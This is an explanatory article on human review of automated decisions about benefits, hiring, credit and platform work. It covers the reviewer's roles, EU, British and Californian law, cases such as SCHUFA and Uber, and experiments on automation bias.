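# Human review of automated decisions and how far it can represent the people affected

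## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely shapes, whether the software follows fixed rules or a model learned from past data. Public agencies use automated decisions to determine who receives a benefit, employers to screen job applicants, banks to grant credit and hospitals to identify patients at risk. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software and answers for its decisions. Deployers commonly promise that a member of staff, the reviewer, will check the software's output. A human is in the loop when a reviewer must act on each output, or each output of a selected kind, before it takes effect.

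The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the phrase more broadly in *Humans in the Loop*. They count anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm, including a doctor choosing whether to consult a diagnostic tool. Their definition deliberately does not require the person to be effective, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. A human can therefore be in the loop, by this definition, without improving the decisions.

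Whether a system has a human in the loop also depends on how its task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to move the car to the requested floor, nobody is in the loop now that lifts have no operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is. An organisation can therefore find a human in the loop of almost any system by defining the task broadly enough.

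### One claim, from data to appeal

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Its software flags 1,000 of them for refusal, and 100 of those flags are wrong because the claimants qualify under the office's own rules.

The office starts with the claim form and the tax and payroll records that it matches to the claimant's name. The software uses these to compute a score between 0 and 100 for how likely it is that the claimant's income exceeds the limit for the benefit. It flags any claim that scores 80 or more, a threshold set by managers, and the office pays the rest automatically. A reviewer then sees the flagged claim on a screen, with the score, a line or two of reasons and whichever records the designers chose to display. The reviewer approves the refusal or overrides it, which means deciding to depart from the automated output. The office sends the claimant a notice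 of the result, and a claimant who disagrees can appeal.

By the time the claim reaches the screen, other people have made most of the choices that govern it. They chose the target, which is income above a limit but could have been, say, hardship. They also chose the criteria, meaning which facts count and how, and set the threshold that determines which cases a reviewer sees. Each month 9,000 claims never reach the screen, so the reviewer cannot notice mistakes in them. Crootof and colleagues observe more generally that people select the training data and the inputs and ask the question that the system answers, but are overlooked once attention turns to the single decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the output an operator sees often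 reflects a series of analytical steps and decisions that the system has already completed.

If 100 of 1,000 flagged claimants were flagged wrongly, a reviewer who approves every flag will be right 900 times, while one who overrides every flag will rescue those 100 but also pay 900 people who do not qualify. The reviewer needs to find the 100, and a high rate of agreement with the software shows very little about whether they are doing so.

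### Case errors and rule errors

Suppose the office attaches another man's payroll record to a claim because he has the same name as the claimant. The software scores the claim at 95 and flags it. Even if the income limit is sound, the result is wrong for this claimant. A wrong result in one case under a sound rule is a case error. A reviewer who opens the payroll record and notices the unfamiliar employer can correct the error in a minute.

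Now suppose the office measures income as an average over the previous three months. A fruit picker whose season ended in September claims in October, when she has no wage, but her average is over the limit. The records are hers, the arithmetic is correct and the score is high for good reason, yet the office refuses someone the benefit exists to support. This is a rule error, a wrong result that follows from the system's target, criteria or threshold, however correctly the office applies them. A careful reviewer will find nothing to correct in the file, and the office will refuse every other seasonal worker in her position.

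People could disagree about whether she should have saved during the summer and whether three months is a fair period. Checking her payslips won't resolve this, because the disagreement is about what the benefit is for.

The 100 wrong flags are all case errors, because the office's own rules are the standard for counting them. Any rule errors are among the 900 refusals counted as correct, so the office's error rate excludes them. The threshold makes the two kinds of error harder to separate. Each wrong flag is a mistake about one claimant, but the office could change the number of such mistakes by moving the threshold, and its decision to accept one wrong flag in ten is part of the rule.

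### In, on and over the loop

A person can have one of several roles in an automated decision, and the names for these roles vary. A person in the loop acts before the output takes effect, so no refusal leaves the benefits office until the reviewer has approved it. A person on the loop watches the system run by itself and can step in. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission gives the example of a driver who follows a route planned by a navigation system and can change the settings during the trip when the road ahead is congested.

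A person over the loop adjusts how the system behaves across many cases, without changing individual outputs. Suade Labs, one of the firms in the Singapore framework, sells software that helps financial institutions meet their reporting duties. It normally tunes its model to prefer false positives (false alarms) to false negatives (misses). Some of its users wanted the reverse, so Suade keeps a person over the loop who can retune the model for them.

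A company can also leave people out of the loop. Grab, a ride-hailing company, does this for trip allocations. It makes more than 5,000 of them a minute, and it decided that nobody could review them at that speed and that a poor allocation seldom does much harm.

The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* separates real-time monitoring from the broader work of shaping how people use and evaluate a system over time. It calls the broader work "human-in-command", a term the European Commission also uses. The distinction seems worth keeping under any label, because the two kinds of error have to be corrected from different positions. The reviewer in the loop can help the man with the common name, but only somebody over the loop can change the three-month average.

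### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human in the loop rarely specify what they want the human for. They distinguish nine roles, and one person may hold several at once. The person may take over when the system breaks down (resilience), give reasons for the result (justificatory), slow the process (friction), preserve a human job ("warm body"), or help others use the system (interface), as a tax adviser does when entering a client's details into specialised software. The remaining four roles, correction, dignity, accountability and standing in, cover most of what deployers promise to affected people, meaning those who bear the consequences of a decision or of the system behind it.

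Correction comes in three forms. Error correction catches outputs that are factually wrong. Situational correction adjusts an output that is reasonable in general but wrong in a particular case. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that a blood transfusion is available, so a physician whose patient is a Jehovah's Witness should discount the estimate. Bias correction addresses outputs that may fit the data well but reproduce a bias that conflicts with social values. Error correction and situational correction mostly address case errors. Bias often comes from the rule, and someone who reads one file at a time will have trouble seeing it, because a refusal like the fruit picker's looks ordinary until someone compares it with many others.

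The best-known figures on how well human reviewers correct automated decisions come from Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a system called MIDAS to look for fraud. Without human involvement, MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, accused those who failed to answer of fraud, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because this was not an experiment and the cases that reached a reviewer may have been different to begin with. An error rate of 44% is also high for fraud accusations that a person has checked. The state nonetheless settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every fraud determination.

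Proponents of the argument from dignity hold that letting a machine decide a serious matter treats a person as an object, and reduces them to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called their "data shadow". In the strong version, another human being's attention is a form of respect in itself. In a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find perhaps more palatable, the human matters because she hears the circumstances, gives reasons and lets the claimant answer back. Tal Zarsky, another legal scholar, has called the strong version "neo-Luddite". Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a further argument, which appears in a review in the online law journal Jotwell. They hold that in a liberal democracy, those who exercise judgement should be open to judgement in their turn. Unlike software, a benefits reviewer could lose her job and have to claim benefits herself.

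Accountability means that someone answers for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be fair when the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a person without these a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for events she could not affect. Elish also calls the nearest operator a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the operator protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it, as the front of a car protects the driver.

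The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors, shows how a person can be held responsible for an accident while the fault in the system's design goes largely uncorrected. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer steering control without realising it. The notification of which station was steering was in type so small that neither helmsman took it in. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

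Standing in is the most ambiguous of the four roles. Crootof and colleagues write that someone in this role may prove that something has been done or may "stand in for other humans and human values", but they discuss only the first. In that sense, the human is there to show that the authorities have acted in case something is wrong with the automation, and they suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose. They expressly set aside who the reviewer is and how representative she is. Having a reviewer present does not establish that she can represent other people or their values.

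These roles need different powers, so success in one is weak evidence of success in another. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. A liability sponge need only be present. A reviewer in the benefits office might telephone all 1,000 flagged claimants, listen patiently, explain the rule and sign every refusal in her own name. Many of the claimants may feel that the office has treated them with respect, and they would know whom to blame, but all 100 wrong refusals would still go out. A colleague might silently find and reverse all 100 without giving any claimant a hearing, and neither reviewer would have helped the fruit picker.

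The roles can also conflict. A deployer may accept a less accurate process to protect dignity, a trade-off that Crootof and colleagues call debatably worthwhile. Professionals who want to protect their jobs may present their role as correcting errors, which makes it harder to ask whether better software would correct more of them.

### Who speaks, when, and about what

A reviewer works for the organization that deploys the automated system. The people affected may include some who never appear in that organization's files, such as a claimant's children or people who don't apply because the form discourages them. Those affected can speak for themselves by contesting decisions or taking part in consultations, both of which differ from review.

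| | Who speaks | When | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | A person whom the deployer appoints | Usually before the decision takes effect | One output in one file |
| Contestation | The affected person, or someone acting for them | Usually after the notice | The decision in their own case |
| Consultation | Affected people, or representatives they recognise | Ideally before the deployer builds or buys the system, and again while it runs | What the system should do, or whether it should exist |

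Review and contestation can overlap. Another official normally reviews an appeal, and Crootof and colleagues accept that a process arguably has a human in the loop if a human reviews a contested decision immediately, before anyone carries it out. Contestation differs in that the affected person starts it and chooses what to dispute.

Consultation is easier to confuse with review, because deployers and regulators often discuss both under the heading of human oversight. The EDPS recommends that workers' representatives and affected communities have "a seat at the table" when organisations design and deploy these systems. It says this in a passage about operators' intentions, arguing that such involvement helps make operators motivated and accountable. That may well be true, but taking part in design also gives people a say over targets and criteria, which operators generally have no authority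 to change.

A reviewer confirms the decision to refuse the fruit picker, because it applies the rule correctly to what is in her file. On appeal, she can explain that she has had no wage since September, but the official who hears her will have to refuse her again unless he has the power to set the three-month average aside. In a consultation, she or a seasonal workers' union could object to the average before the office adopted it, though the office might hear them out and adopt it anyway.

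## What does the law require of reviewers, and when must affected people be consulted?

In the European Union, the law limits when the benefits office could refuse claims without human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused benefit meets that description, and a refused loan or a lost income usually does too. Newer laws in the EU, Britain and California add requirements for who the reviewer must be and what they must be able to do. Far fewer provisions require deployers to consult affected people, and the strongest of those concern work.

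### What "solely" means

The EU's Court of Justice treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that binds the deployer whether or not anyone objects, although the article is worded like a right that a person has to invoke. A deployer may decide without a human only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

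A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. This intervention happens after the decision and only on request, so it is closer to contestation than to the review that deployers usually promise. If a statute authorises the automation, it must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not specify them. A public benefits office would normally rely on such a statute. Germany's social code, for instance, lets an agency fully automate a decision if nothing in the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must still consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated procedure would miss.

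A deployer can also avoid Article 22 altogether by adding a human reviewer, so it may be tempted to appoint one who does nothing. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote that a deployer cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

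The authorities set no minimum time per case or expected override rate. A benefits reviewer who approves 1,000 flags a month based on only a score and two lines of reasons would probably fail their test, because she never considers most of the data. A colleague who opens every file and has the power to reverse a refusal would probably pass.

However, a decision that a person has genuinely reviewed is no longer solely automated, so the claimant loses the Article 22 rights to express a view and contest the result. The claimant has to find those rights in some other law. The man with the wrong payroll record could still use a separate GDPR right to have inaccurate data corrected, but that right would not help the fruit picker, whose data are accurate.

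### Scores that somebody else computes

Banks often use a score from another company to decide on loans, which makes it harder to say who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied such a score about a woman known in court papers as OQ, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves.

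The Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that computing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that treating only the refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

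A loan officer may make the final decision to refuse a loan, but the Court focused on how far the outcome depended on the score, so a deployer who relies on the officer's presence alone is taking a risk. However, the Court gave no percentage for "strongly", and the case concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. It is less clear that the same reasoning covers a benefits office that scores claims with its own software and has its own employee decide them, though the guidelines on token review would often lead to the same result.

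In February 2025 the Court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in a case brought after an Austrian operator refused a woman a mobile phone contract. It held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Such an explanation lets people see what the rule is but doesn't give them a say in it.

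### The Uber case

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained about Uber to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* counts 171 complainants and says the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022.

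Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate a fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension, and the AP found that persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

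The AP decided on 17 August 2026 that these were solely automated decisions, citing what the CNIL describes as a complete absence of human intervention. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. The AP fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The legal maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the maximum for Uber was about €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half of what the law allowed.

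The EDPB says Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to Reuters, the company calls the fine disproportionate and argues that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. It also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation for low ratings, though Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports the weaker claim that Uber no longer does this. The company adds that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

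That last figure covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The argument about how short the suspensions were seems more serious, because Article 22 applies only to significant effects, and a court might distinguish a suspension of a few hours from one of several weeks. The dispute over permanent deactivation is factual, and the appeal may settle it.

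The AP found no human involvement, so its decision offers little guidance on reviews that exist but are weak. In a more relevant Dutch case, drivers sued Uber for deactivating them over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had examined the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

Suppose Uber now has an employee review every deactivation for low ratings. She can check that the ratings belong to the right driver and discount a malicious one. If the driver's average really is below the threshold, she will probably confirm the deactivation. A driver who thinks the threshold is too high, or that passengers should not decide who keeps a job, is disputing the rule itself. The prohibition that Uber was fined for breaking does not require the company to discuss the rule with him.

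### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, attaches most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists these as including AI that evaluates eligibility for public benefits, screens job applicants, manages workers or assesses creditworthiness. The National Law Review's commentary on the Uber fine points out that a system can be high-risk even when a human formally makes the final decision. A deployer therefore cannot avoid the Act by appointing a reviewer. However, the Act covers only AI, which generally excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The benefits office's three-month average might be such software, even if a learned model computes the rest of the score.

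Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information contradicts it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

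Neither article requires a person to approve every output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, where two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

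Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms they may suffer and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The benefits office would therefore have to record that seasonal workers were at risk, provided it had recognised the risk.

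Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions that are only partly automated, but it does not entitle the person to have the decision changed.

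The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July. Articles 14, 26 and 27 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties, so it appears to keep its original date, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

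### Britain, California and the coming checks on recruiters

Britain has moved away from the EU's prohibition. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version of the GDPR in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

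The Act permits most solely automated decisions, even though its new definition seems stricter. It keeps strict limits mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnicity. Deployers must tell people about a significant decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it, so for most decisions British law guarantees a reviewer to people who ask for one.

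In California, by contrast, Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, the employer may not use the output, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that draws on law firms' summaries.

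On paper, this instruction is more demanding than the EU's, because it requires reviewers to have a reason for agreeing with the software, whereas the EU requires that they be able to disagree with it. A June committee analysis for the California Legislature called the task an "independent investigation", though legislators amended the bill several times after that. Enforcement looks weaker, since penalties stop at $500 per violation, workers cannot sue under the Act, and they learn about the system only after the employer has used it. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required advance notice.

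SmarterArticles also describes a case that shows the limits of corroboration. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year at a Baltimore warehouse with a workforce of about 2,500. Its software tracked how long each worker's scanner sat idle and generated warnings and dismissals, which the company said supervisors could override. A reviewer could easily have corroborated the idle minutes, which may well have been accurate. In 2021, after sustained criticism, Amazon began to average idle time over a longer period, a rule change that no reviewer of single cases could have made.

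The EDPB announced in November 2026 that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would examine automated screening of job candidates. Authorities that choose to take part will look at the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and at candidates' right of access to information. They have not yet published their method. One difficulty will be that software can decide a candidate's outcome without rejecting them. *Automated Recruitment*, an article by the compliance vendor Privacy Track, gives the example of a tool that hides low-ranked candidates from the recruiter's default view.

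Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, issued a warning about a tool that a company planned to use to score and rank CVs. The company had described the tool as support for human decisions. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports that the AEPD replied that the person deciding must be able to assess the score critically and reach an independent conclusion. A warning is preventive and carries no penalty, so it shows how the authority interprets the law but does not establish that anyone broke it.

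### When a deployer must ask

The GDPR contains a duty to consult. A deployer must assess the impact of any processing that is likely to put people at high risk before starting it. This includes systematic evaluations of people that lead to significant decisions, whether or not a reviewer takes part. Article 35(9) also requires the deployer to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", subject to the protection of commercial or public interests and security.

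The deployer makes the first judgement about what is appropriate. In separate guidelines of 2017, the data protection authorities suggested seeking views through a survey or by asking staff representatives. A deployer that does not ask should record why, for example because asking would be disproportionate or would reveal its business plans. If it asks but goes against the answers, it should record its reasons for that too. It does not have to publish any of this, so the people concerned may never learn that it considered asking them.

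Under the AI Act, consulting affected people is optional in the assessment required by Article 27. According to recital 96, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required larger deployers to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to give the bodies they approached six weeks to respond. It would also have required employers to consult workers' representatives before using high-risk AI, with a view to reaching an agreement. Article 26 of the final Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives, though it leaves existing duties to consult in place.

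Platform workers have the strongest rights under EU law. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and it has rules on both review and consultation. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of significant decisions and ask the platform to review them, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline reviewers for overriding the software.

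The directive removes the words "where appropriate" from the duty to consult, so platforms must seek the views of workers and their representatives when they assess the impact of automated systems on personal data. They must also inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. At least every two years, the platform must involve the representatives in evaluating the effects of its automated decisions. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, it must take steps that may include changing or abandoning the system. This evaluation is one of the few legal duties aimed directly at rule errors.

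Consultation lets workers' representatives give their views but not veto a decision. The right to be consulted about new systems also covers only the representatives of workers in an employment relationship, and many platforms treat their riders and drivers as self-employed. The directive tries to reduce this problem by presuming employment where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, as The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains.

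Delay weakens the rights further. A directive generally binds a private company only once a state has written it into national law, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Eight states, including Germany, had not even published a draft, and France's labour minister had conceded that the country would be late. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which can fine them.

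Germany is not on the list, but an older law already gives German employees a stronger right. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The employer also needs the council's consent to guidelines for selecting staff, including any it draws up with the help of AI.

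It is only partly true that the law requires human review and lets deployers decide whether to consult the people affected.

| Law | Must a person review the decision? | Must the deployer ask affected people? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if the effects are significant, unless a contract, a statute or consent permits automation | Only "where appropriate" |
| AI Act, Annex III systems | A competent person must oversee the system, but need not check each output | No, though employers must inform workers |
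| British GDPR since 2026 | Usually only on request | Only "where appropriate" |
| California's SB 947 | Yes, if the employer relies primarily on software to discipline or dismiss | The published summaries list no such duty |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, before restricting, suspending or closing an account | Yes |
| German Works Constitution Act | No | Yes, through the works council, whose agreement the employer needs |

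The law requires review less often than deployers' promises suggest. The GDPR allows a statute to dispense with it, and British law mostly offers it on request. Only the Platform Work Directive and the German Works Constitution Act make consultation compulsory, and both govern relations between workers and those who direct them. This is probably because employees often have unions or works councils with a recognised right to speak for them, while people who claim benefits or apply for loans rarely have an equivalent. If the fruit picker spent the winter delivering meals in Italy as an employee of a platform, the company would have to consult her representatives before it introduced a new system for rating riders. The benefits office, however, could adopt its three-month average without consulting her, as long as it first recorded that asking her was not appropriate.

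## How often do reviewers correct an automated system's mistakes?

A reviewer who can overrule software may still overrule it in the wrong cases. The value of review depends on how often the reviewer overturns wrong outputs and how often she overturns right ones. Nobody has a general figure for either rate. Some studies find that people pass on a system's bias almost unchanged, while others find that staff notice faulty scores or make better decisions with a score than without one. The studies differ a lot in what participants knew and what researchers measured, which probably explains much of the conflict.

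### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the share of flags that are wrong, h the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and f the share of right flags that they overturn. Out of N flags, e × N are wrong before review. Reviewers correct h × e × N of these, but they also create f × (1 − e) × N new errors. The total number of errors therefore falls only if

h × e > f × (1 − e).

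In the benefits office, the software flags 1,000 claims a month for refusal and 100 of the flags are wrong, so e, the share of flags that are wrong, is 10%. If the reviewer overturns half of the wrong flags and only 5% of the right ones, she corrects 50 errors but creates 45 by paying people who do not qualify. Her review therefore reduces the total number of errors from 100 to 95.

This reviewer does much better than chance. If she had overturned the same number of flags at random, she would have corrected nine or ten errors and created about 85, leaving roughly 176. The office still gains little because there are nine right flags for every wrong one. Rearranged, the condition is that h divided by f must exceed (1 − e) divided by e. With one flag in ten wrong, she must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one to reduce the number of errors.

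The requirement gets stricter as the software improves. If only 4% of flags were wrong, the ratio would have to exceed 24. The same reviewer would then correct 20 errors and create 48, leaving the office with 68 errors instead of 40.

The calculation above treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they may not be. A wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent, while a wrong payment costs the office money it might recover later. If the office counts a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong payment, the same reviewer reduces the weighted total of errors from 300 to 195, or by 35% rather than 5%. If it counts a wrong payment as twice as bad as a wrong refusal, review raises the total from 100 to 140. With a weight of a for each wrong refusal and b for each wrong payment, review helps only if a × h × e exceeds b × f × (1 − e). The office can measure h and f by studying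 reviewers, but it has to choose a and b, and people who claim benefits might well choose different values.

The calculation also depends on how the office defines an error. If the reviewer decides to pay the fruit picker, the office will count this as wrongly overturning a correct flag. An override that corrects a rule error therefore makes the reviewer look less accurate.

### Measuring automation bias

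Automation bias reduces h, because the reviewer follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, distinguish two forms. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without considering contrary information. For example, a benefits reviewer might approve a refusal even though the payroll record she has open belongs to the wrong man. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

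People can also trust a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when the tool is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly concerned diagnostic tasks, such as monitoring a cockpit or identifying a disease, where a person could in principle find out the truth. Research on aversion has mostly concerned forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where any method will sometimes be wrong. Checking whether a payroll record belongs to a claimant is closer to diagnosis, while deciding whether a borrower will repay is a forecast.

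Agreement rates don't reliably show either tendency. In the benefits office, a perfect reviewer would approve 900 of the 1,000 flags, and the reviewer who leaves 95 errors approves 905.

To measure automation bias, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong, and they need to know how people would have decided those cases without it. Suppose an automated score wrongly flags 100 claimants. Officials who don't see the score would refuse 30 of them, while reviewers who see it refuse 50. The advice then accounts for 20 of the 50 wrong refusals, and people would have made the other 30 anyway.

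A deployer could estimate h and f by having a separate team decide a random sample of flagged cases from scratch, but the sample would have to be large. Among 200 flags, only about 20 would be wrong. If reviewers had caught ten of those, the true value of h could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. Researchers avoid this problem by planting bad advice in an experiment, or occasionally by finding a deployer whose system gave bad advice by accident.

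### Experiments with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct advice after being warned that it could discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants simulated work by adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate borrowing, they received a small sum that tripled in value and chose how much to send back to the lender.

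The researchers then trained models to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, researchers had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They gave 460 of the professionals no advice, 474 advice from a fair model and 477 advice from a generic one. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told the group advised by the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

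The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic advice as the fair advice. Without advice, they tended to favour women and Germans. Fair advice removed the bias against men, but generic advice replaced it with one against women. Fair advice did not reduce the bias towards Germans, and professionals given generic advice also discriminated against Italians.

The advice influenced the professionals, but they often overrode it. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model completely, and on average those who received advice earned no more than those who did not. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The overrides cancelled out the benefit of the models' accuracy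 and did not prevent discrimination.

The incentives may have contributed to this. The generic banking model was right about 92% of the time and the fair one about 85%, though the researchers did not test either model on a separate set of applicants. Someone paid for choosing good performers therefore had some reason to follow the generic model's discriminatory advice. Real employers and lenders may give reviewers a similar incentive.

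Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw their job as representing their employer's point of view. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and complained that they seldom learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Interviews with 13 volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but the answers suggest that some discriminatory decisions come from people doing what they think their employer wants. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and may perpetuate discrimination.

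People followed biased advice much more closely in an American study of hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him.

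Each valid choice therefore had to favour one racial group by two to one. This let the researchers estimate how often participants favoured white candidates and how that changed with the advice. They simulated the advice to control its bias. In the moderate condition, they either copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates. In the severe condition, the simulated system recommended candidates from only one group.

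| Advice for high-status jobs | Estimated probability of choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% |

When the advice was neutral or moderately biased, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the recommendations. They resisted severely biased advice only slightly. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices after seeing them, so scepticism gave limited protection.

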